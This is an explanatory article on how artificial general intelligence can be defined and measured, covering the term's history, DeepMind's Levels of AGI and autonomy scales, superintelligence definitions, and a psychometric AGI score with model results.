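# Defining artificial general intelligence by capability, task coverage and human oversight

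## What a definition of artificial general intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with broad ability at roughly the human level. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which does one kind of job, such as playing chess or recommending videos. Researchers, companies and governments use the term but have never agreed on what a system must do to qualify.

The lack of an agreed definition can complicate forecasts, policies and claims that AGI has arrived. Much of the apparent dispute over when AGI will arrive comes from forecasters predicting different things, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Some government policies mention AGI, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish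 Line?* that changing the definition could change how those policies apply. In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that it had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares the model's results with the tests that researchers have proposed.

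### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, on the arms races that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might start. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people at tasks such as running a factory, flying an airplane or planning a battle, but did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

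Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and a second group came up with it independently. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is real too. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for a better title and getting "Artificial General Intelligence" from Shane Legg, who had worked for him. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who also worked on the book, told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

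Mitchell describes the new name as an attempt to get back to AI's original goal after projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had drawn the field towards single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, saw it as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everybody else, although some of the "narrow" work, including game playing, later helped the whole field. Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein held a first AGI workshop in 2006, and a yearly conference began in 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel says the conferences were deliberately neutral about how to build AGI. That neutrality probably helped the community grow, and it let people with quite different machines in mind share one label.

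Companies then adopted the term. Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI company DeepMind with Legg and others, named AGI as an ambition in a talk in San Francisco in August 2010, according to a magazine article on the website of SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. DeepMind later described AGI as its long-term aim, and OpenAI used the term in its 2018 charter.

### Generality and performance

Generality is the number of kinds of task a system can take on, and performance is how well it does them. The two vary independently. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any human but can do very little else. An early chatbot built on a large language model would attempt a poem, a recipe or a legal letter, but often did all of them badly. Musser makes this point with much the same examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

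Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google emphasizes generality, and so concludes that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He argues that although developers train these models only to predict the next word, doing that well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and there is no limit to what a user can ask of a model that has both. Someone who also requires skilled performance can accept each of these steps and still deny that those models were AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from far less text than a person reads, whereas current models are trained on most of the internet. These different standards may help explain the disagreement on a panel that Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, described to IEEE Spectrum, where one speaker thought AGI might never happen and another thought it already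 had.

Generality also comes in degrees. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* classifies systems as either narrow or general. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that this treats breadth as yes-or-no. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they instead proposed five levels of generality, the highest of which covers the full range of human cognitive tasks.

A more radical objection is that nothing is truly general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) bases this objection on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result showing that no single learning method works best for every problem. It argues that people are specialised too, so copying their range is a poor goal. The theorem is less of a problem for definitions than it first appears, because it covers all conceivable problems, including those with no pattern to learn.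 A definition that lists its tasks avoids the objection, but somebody then has to decide which tasks to list.

### Turning a definition into a test

Operationalising a claim means turning it into a procedure that gives a yes, a no or a number. For example, to test the claim that an AI system checks invoices as well as a trained bookkeeper, an auditor could take 200 correct invoices, plant one error in each of 40, and give all 200 to the system and to each of 20 trained bookkeepers. The system passes if it finds at least as many planted errors as the median bookkeeper and raises no more false alarms.

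The invoices and the scoring rule form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. The auditor's list of planted errors is the ground truth, meaning the correct answers, known independently of whoever is taking the test. The test setup is the software around the model. It determines whether the model has a calculator, whether it can look back at earlier invoices and how many attempts it gets.

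A system that passes could still miss errors in real invoices that the auditor never thought of planting. Mitchell has a related worry about giving AI systems the bar exam or school tests. A person with a high score can usually do many other things the exam does not test, but a machine with the same score may not be able to. The invoice test also works only because the auditor knew the answers beforehand, which nobody does for new research.

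### The choices inside every definition

A definition that uses the phrase "human-level" has to say which humans it means. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase has no definite meaning, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because there is no standard set of tasks or way of adding up abilities. That is true of the phrase on its own, but a tester can fix the problem by naming a reference group, meaning the people with whom the system is compared. The choice of group can change the result, since a model might beat the typical adult on a medical exam and lose to every practising doctor. Definitions also differ on whether a system has to match the group or beat it. Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, compared four definitions and found that only OpenAI's required outperforming people.

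Whether a machine counts as generally intelligent can depend on which tasks the definition includes. One early proposal, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that a machine should be able to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell says that as robots continued to struggle to handle objects, common definitions shifted towards what a person can do at a computer. That leaves out a lot of what people do for a living. Baum and Villasenor noted that most of the ten most common American jobs on the recruitment site Indeed in March 2023, which included cashier, janitor, construction worker and bartender, need skilled hands.

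A definition also has to say how to combine the scores from different areas. An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 95 out of 100 in nine areas and 5 in the tenth averages 86, but it would fail a rule that requires at least 50 in every area. Whether an average or a minimum is better depends on whether the other areas rely on the weak one, as they rely on memory in most long jobs. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage used a count instead. They proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

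How long a task an AI model can handle depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that GPT-6 Astra could work independently on tasks of about 12 hours if it had to succeed half the time, but only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80 percent of the time. An employer who can easily check and discard failed work may accept the 50 percent standard, while a hospital would want one well above 80 percent.

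How much help the system gets can matter as much. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. One argument for allowing the adapter is that human players also remember their own thoughts. An argument for the standard setup is that it treats every company's model alike. If a definition doesn't specify limits on tools, memory, time or cost, the tester has to choose between the two setups.

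Finally, a definition has to settle who judges whether a system meets it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes asking of any definition who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the threshold. A company that profits from a "yes" may still have a sound definition, but an outsider has reason to want independent checking. Aguilera Briones also took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and the learning of new skills did not, and the economic ones could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera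 Briones alone picked and scored the definitions, so the exact pattern deserves some caution, but it is hard to dispute that the verdict on a single claim can change with the definition.

### Values in the choice of definition

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls companies' definitions "very clearly political instruments". In *Unsocial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper from the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart make the same criticism of academic definitions too. They classify the choices in defining AGI that evidence alone cannot settle. These include which tasks count, what role physical skill plays, how much generality matters, and whether a machine must think in a human-like way. They also include whether intelligence belongs to individuals or to groups, and whether it covers judging which goals are worth pursuing or only skill in reaching them.

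Their main argument is that intelligence, like health, is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Deciding which abilities make up intelligence therefore partly means deciding which abilities are worth having. One of their examples is a 2023 essay in which Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while conceding that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the essay never explains why arithmetic and factual accuracy matter less than translation or writing code. They find undeclared values even in *Levels of AGI*, which was meant to provide a neutral common language. *Levels of AGI* rejects a rival definition, which requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because pursuing it might be unsafe. Safety may be an excellent reason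 to reject that definition, but the paper had not listed safety as a goal.

Measurement is still useful, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not say that values are a flaw. Once a definition fixes its tasks and its pass mark, people with opposed politics can check whether a system passes. The criticism applies when someone then concludes that the system is AGI, as if nobody had chosen the test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people whom the technology would affect to have a say in that choice, and they doubt that publishing the reasoning would be enough. They compare the problem to the UN's climate reports, where 89 percent of government reviews of the summary for policymakers come from developed countries and lay readers rarely have the expertise to work out an alternative. They offer no test of their own, and they concede that definitions tied to social context might be harder to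 operationalise.

### Three families of definition

Authors group definitions of artificial general intelligence in different ways. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts them into four families: breadth of tasks, transfer of learning to new tasks, lists of capabilities, and a single underlying mechanism. Sorting them by what a tester would have to measure gives three families.

Definitions by ability level compare a system's performance with that of people. *Levels of AGI* assigns systems to ranked levels, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Tests of how efficiently a system learns something new also belong in this group. Testers can run all of these without waiting for the system to change the economy, and separate scores show where it is weak. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* raises the standing objection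 that no list of capabilities is ever complete and that a bundle of narrow skills may not amount to general intelligence.

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence are based on how much of people's work a machine can take over. The best-known is in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work". Earlier, in 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. How much work machines can take over matters directly to people's livelihoods, but the measurement depends on how the tester divides work into jobs and whether unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, counts.

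The remaining family of definitions places AGI at the point where people can no longer find the system's errors. A tester would give an overseer, the person or team who checks the output, a mixture of right and wrong answers and count how many of the wrong ones the overseer catches. The result depends on the overseer's skill, time and tools as well as on the AI. To score the overseer, the tester also has to know which answers are wrong, and that knowledge becomes scarce just as the definition begins to apply.

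## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The best-known scale of ability levels comes from Google DeepMind. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), usually called *Levels of AGI*, rates AI systems on how well they perform compared with skilled people and on whether they are narrow or general. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier, co-wrote the paper. The team wrote it in September 2023 and last revised it in 2025. DeepMind researchers still use its levels when they define AGI.

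### Six principles

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter, and concluded that a useful definition should follow six principles:

1. Define AGI by what a system can do, not by how it does it. The system need not think like a person or be conscious.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Count cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skill makes a system more general but is not a requirement.
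4. Judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even when those tasks are hard to score. Researchers call this ecological validity.
6. Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

"Levels of AGI" gives practical reasons for most of these principles. It objects that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone, often shows how easy people are to fool. It sets consciousness aside because there is no agreed way to detect it. It judges systems by their potential rather than their deployment because law, ethics or custom might keep a capable system out of a job. The idea of stages comes from the levels of driving automation, which made it easier to discuss policy and progress on self-driving cars.

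The argument in "Levels of AGI" for leaving physical tasks out of the definition is weaker. The paper points out that most definitions leave them out and that robots lag behind other AI, but a lag doesn't show that a skill is inessential. The paper also acknowledges that a system may need a body to learn some of what it must know about the world.

### The performance levels

The scale has five levels of performance above a baseline with no AI. Morris and colleagues gave the examples below, mostly in 2023, and called the placements approximate.

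| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
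| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

A general system earns a level by reaching that level's cut-off on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. "Levels of AGI" estimated that the leading language models in 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. The paper placed most existing definitions of AGI at the Competent level and OpenAI's closer to Exceptional.

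The 2023 placements are now out of date, most clearly in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report that Legg also co-wrote, lists recent AI results, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch. The report still describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to be AGI. In September 2026, Legg and two colleagues introduced the DeepMind Institute, the company's new outlet for essays, with the words "As we near AGI".

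### Rating an uneven system

Suppose a system scores at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 70 of 100 cognitive tasks and at the 30th percentile on the other 30. A system is assigned the highest level whose cut-off it reaches on enough tasks, so its level depends on how many tasks count as enough.

If "most tasks" means more than half, the 70 strong tasks are enough and the system is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 90 of the 100, the system is only Emerging, because those 90 would have to include 20 of the weak tasks. No reading of "most" makes it Competent, although its average percentile, 75.5, falls in the Competent range.

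Morris and colleagues do not set a single threshold for the share of tasks a system must perform. In different places they require "most" tasks, "the majority" of a benchmark and "a very high percentage" of it. They give 90 percent as an example of a possible rule but decline to adopt it.

The rating also depends on who counts as skilled. Suppose one of the weak tasks is programming, and 100 out of 1,000 adults can program, 20 of them professionally. The system beats 6 of the 20 professionals, 69 of the 80 amateurs and all 900 people who cannot program. This puts it at the 30th percentile of professionals, the 75th percentile of people who can program and the 97.5th percentile of all adults.

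"Levels of AGI" clearly excludes comparison with all adults. For English writing, it would compare a system only with literate, fluent adults, which suggests that amateurs count. If the other weak tasks rose to the 75th percentile in the same way, the system would be Competent even under the 90 percent rule. It could be rated Emerging, Competent or Expert without any change in its outputs.

"Competent" is also harder to reach than it sounds, because each task has its own group of skilled people. A system that matched the median practitioner in each of programming, translation, bookkeeping and contract law would have a range of skills that hardly any individual has. Genewein and colleagues equate Competent AGI with "median human-level" performance on most cognitive tasks. If they mean the median of all adults, that standard is much easier to meet, since the median adult cannot program.

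### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate how independently people let a system work on a separate scale of autonomy.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Ability that would probably make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
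| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works on its own | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

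In this scheme, greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to allow. The owner of a self-driving car might take the wheel for pleasure, to teach a learner or because a storm has blocked the sensors, and the car would be just as capable as before. Similarly, if the definition of AGI required a system to work without supervision, the system would stop being AGI whenever its owner decided to check its work. OpenAI's charter does include autonomy in its definition, which requires "highly autonomous systems". Some other definitions go further and use the failure of human oversight as the test for AGI.

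Events since 2023 support rating ability and autonomy on separate scales, but not the way the table pairs their levels. "Levels of AGI" predicted that full autonomy would need an Exceptional AGI. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has autonomously found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, yet they do not think any current model is AGI. At least in software, developers have given AI a good deal of autonomy before it reached the predicted level of ability.

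It is hard to test a system's ability separately from the human supervision it receives. A system might draft contracts at the 60th percentile of lawyers if a lawyer corrects it halfway through, but at the 20th if it works alone. "Levels of AGI" puts Mechanical Turk at Level 0, which suggests that a machine should get no credit for work people do. But it also counts knowing when to ask for help as one of the abilities AGI needs, so a tester cannot simply ban all contact with people.

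### No benchmark and few human scores

Morris and colleagues supplied no benchmark for their levels. They thought the choice of tasks too complex, and too much in need of views from other organisations and disciplines, for one paper. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks, including open-ended ones that need human judgement. They left open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. (DeepMind later proposed a framework of separate cognitive abilities.)

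"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools. For self-driving cars, it leans towards comparing the car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. The same reasoning would let programmers and lawyers use AI, in which case the human standard would rise as AI improved.

Percentiles require scores from people, but developers mostly report the share of tasks that a model completes. AGI Society lists 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 percent on another test, AutomationBench. Converting either figure into a level of AGI would require giving the same tasks to a sample of skilled adults. AGI Society also cites a comparison with people on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, where the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of game levels. This comparison is useful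 but covers only one kind of puzzle.

Testing for the higher levels requires larger samples of people. If a tester picks 50 doctors at random, there is a 60 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 50) that none of them is in the top 1 percent. A system could beat all 50 and the tester still wouldn't know whether it was Exceptional. Level 5 requires a comparison with everyone alive, which is conceivable for chess because it has world rankings, but not for drafting wills.

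Without such data, "Levels of AGI" had to estimate its ratings, and it did not always follow its own rule. It rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because the model made better pictures than most people can draw, but the rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw well. It added that the model might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best pictures. A tester therefore has to choose between the fourth principle, which favours scoring what the system can do for a skilled user, and the fifth, which favours scoring what ordinary users get from it.

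### Whether AGI is already here

The most contested choice is how skilled the people in the comparison should be. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set a low bar in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, predicting in 2023 that people would decades later recognise that year's chatbots as the first true examples of AGI. They did not think the models' flaws disqualified them from being AGI, and noted that people often have some of the same flaws. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quoted in January, also based the claim on generality, arguing that language models are not limited to one purpose as earlier systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold were.

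Morris and colleagues replied that generality is not enough if a model can attempt code or mathematics but is not reliably correct. They placed the 2023 argument at their Emerging level. The psychologist Gary Marcus was blunter. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), he put the claim in a long line of "breathless predictions" about AGI.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a stronger version of the argument in Nature in early 2026. They require depth as well as breadth, meaning strong performance in areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence in an account for the University of California. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, and in a 2025 Turing test judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The second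 is winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two tiers and that few people ever reach the third.

Chen's main argument is that large language models (LLMs) should be judged by the same standard as people. No individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task, and we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for LLMs. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

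If most people are generally intelligent and most people would fail a test, then general intelligence doesn't require passing that test. This is a good argument against requiring expert performance, but it doesn't show that current models qualify. An olympiad medal, which most people could not win, shows that a model is very strong in some area, but not that it can do what nearly everyone can. Morris and colleagues point out that to show a system is not AGI at a given level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Chen and colleagues would need to show that few such tasks remain.

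People can also learn. An adult who cannot program can usually pick up the basics in a few months, which is part of why the adult counts as generally intelligent. Critics object that language models need far more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess player who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took one year. This reply is fair for skills a model already has but less convincing for a new job, where the speed of learning determines whether the model can do the work.

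Philosophers raised two further objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daniel Story noticed that although this definition makes humans the standard, they accuse critics of human-centred bias for including tasks that involve moving a body. Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by outputs at all, because an enormous look-up table could in principle store a good answer to every typed question, and nobody would call it intelligent.

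Maudlin's objection also applies to *Levels of AGI*, which ignores how a system works. A good reply is that the paper is meant to measure what a machine can do. A lookup table that could do every lawyer's job would have the same effect on lawyers whether or not it understood the law. Chen and colleagues cannot give this reply, because they claim that the machines really are intelligent.

### The case for an expert standard

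Others want to compare AI with highly skilled people. In 2022 Marcus proposed five tasks for AGI, including some that few people could do, such as writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and converting mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Goertzel, one of the founders of AGI research, compared GPT-6 Astra with himself. He told Musser that it did nothing he could not do, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

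The best reason for an expert standard is that an AI system's consequences depend on whether it can do expert work. Replacing a surgeon, running a chemical plant or designing a weapon takes more ability than the average adult has. The average adult would score close to zero on such tasks, so a system could beat that score and still be unable to do them. Morris and colleagues similarly expect widespread job losses at the Expert level and the most extreme risks above it.

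That makes expert ability an important threshold, but it doesn't show that a system below it lacks general intelligence. Requiring expert performance across most fields would exclude every human. Genewein and colleagues say that a system with expert-level ability across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

Giving each standard its own name would remove much of the disagreement. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* calls a general system "human-competitive" if it performs a broad range of tasks as well as a typical professional, and "expert-competitive" if it performs them as well as an expert. People could then agree that a model had reached one standard but not the other without arguing over which should be called AGI.

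### Superintelligence measured against groups of experts

The DeepMind scale ends with a system that outperforms every individual human. Tim Genewein, a research scientist at the company, has extended it. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay of 19 November, Genewein (2026) describes general intelligence as a continuum from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The longer report by Genewein and colleagues defines ASI as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

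To explain the continuum, they use a theoretical measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system and μ is a task. V is the system's expected score on the task, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the task. The sum covers every task that a computer could in principle represent, and simpler tasks get more weight. There is no general method for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the sum exactly. Genewein and colleagues therefore use the formula to argue that intelligence rises along a continuum, rather than to grade real systems. AGI and ASI can then be regions far apart on that continuum, without sharp boundaries.

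They describe the gap roughly. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Even 10,000 experts would put in 100,000 person-years of work, which the system would have to beat in about a year.

The experts in this thought experiment have only the technology of 2010. Human ability grows as tools improve, so without a fixed date the standard would keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI and use it to solve the problem.

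Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as the point where adding a large group of people to the system no longer improves its results. They rejected this "human obsolescence" test because it might set a much higher bar, and because it encourages the mistaken conclusion that people would no longer matter. People would still have to decide which results were worth having, even if they could add no useful thinking.

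No one could recruit 10,000 experts for a ten-year control group and take away every tool invented since 2010. A rough substitute is to test AI on problems that whole research fields have failed to solve, and AI has begun to solve some of them. But solving a few such problems would not be enough, because the definition covers virtually every domain. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, because it does nothing else.

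## Ten cognitive abilities scored against an educated adult

Morris and colleagues left open which tasks a tester should use. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a list that draws on the tests psychologists give people. They define AGI as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least match those of a well-educated adult. A system gets an "AGI Score" from 0 to 100 percent, and 100 percent counts as AGI. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Gary Marcus, who had dismissed earlier claims that AGI had arrived; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence behind the tests.

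### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It grew out of a century of research in which psychologists gave people many different tests and checked which scores rose and fell together. For example, people who know a lot of words usually also know a lot of facts, which suggests that one ability underlies both. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find a small number of such abilities in a large table of scores.

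CHC theory arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering which name goes with which face. These form broad abilities, such as visual processing and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top level is a single general factor, *g*, included because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-to-one now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

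McGrew's list has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as smell and touch, and turned the rest into ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. The table gives the scores they reported in 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
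| General knowledge | Explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Calculate the odds that an airline has overbooked a flight | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
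| Long-term memory storage | Retell a story two days after reading it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

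Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they did not know which abilities matter most in an AI, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. How they divided abilities into domains also affects the total. McGrew's list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If they had done the same and weighted the remaining nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61. Including physical abilities would change the total more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory, but half of its generality score comes from sensing and movement, so a system that could do neither could not score above 50 percent.

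### Adapting human tests for models

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, with examples and pass marks, instead of publishing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. A high score on a public benchmark is usually not enough to pass, because the developer may have trained the model on very similar questions. They recommend rewording questions to check for this.

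Some tests written for people need little adaptation. For science, social science and history, a model must get the top mark on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. For writing, it needs 4 out of 6 on essays from the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. On several other tests, including arithmetic and common sense, the tester turns off web search and other tools.

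The reasoning tests include Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person looks at a grid of shapes and chooses the piece that completes the pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote two private sets, so that no model could have seen the answers, and presented each set both as pictures and in words. In each format, a model gets no points below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th to the 90th, and two from the 90th upwards. GPT-5 got two of the four points. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player must work out the rule for sorting a deck of cards while being told only "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. A model gets one point for making fewer than 15 errors, and GPT-5 did not earn it.

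For the speed tests, the model has to be as fast as an average well-educated adult, and any time it spends "thinking" counts toward its total. This is one reason GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 on speed.

The pass marks vary in difficulty. The tests of verbal fluency only require a model to match a typical well-educated adult. But the top mark on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student in about the top fifth of those who take it, and full marks in mathematics require competition problems and multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas, not just anyone with a college degree. They give no scores for people, so we don't know what a typical graduate would get. It is probably less than 100, which would put GPT-5 less than 43 points behind.

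### Scores since 2025

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from visual and auditory abilities, which the graded version of GPT-4 lacked entirely.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to have graded any later model. In August 2026, their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which came out in November, still relied on the 2025 scores. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5 if it ran as an agent, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 percent. Reasoning scores have very likely risen too, because GPT-6 Astra has since done well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that Hendrycks and colleagues say is related to the card-sorting test. The 57 percent figure therefore describes a 2025 model and should not be used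 for the models of December 2026.

Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, argued with Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) that closing the remaining gaps would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja put the chance of an AGI Score of at least 95 at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. Later models made Khoja more confident in that forecast.

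### Why long-term memory storage scored zero

To test long-term memory storage, a tester gives the model something new, such as a 3,000-word story, a limerick or the names and hobbies of several fictional people. The tester asks about it in a separate session, after about 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and the model may not use external tools. In another test, a user mentions a preference for the Oxford comma, and a week later the tester checks whether the model still uses it without a reminder.

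GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all of this. Developers normally stop changing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, when training ends. During a conversation, the model can use anything in its context window, the text it can process at one time. A new session starts with an empty window, so the model has no information from the last one.

Developers can work around a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very large context window or letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover for a missing ability. In their view, long contexts take a lot of computation and fail when a job builds up weeks of material. They suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

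A product that writes notes at the end of each session and reads them at the start of the next might pass many of these tests, but it is less clear how to score it. The rules forbid "external tools", such as internet search, but it is unclear whether built-in notes are external. One reason not to count the notes is that a person with amnesia who keeps an excellent diary still has amnesia. But an employer who wants to know whether the system can run a three-week project will care only that it remembers what it needs to, wherever the information is stored.

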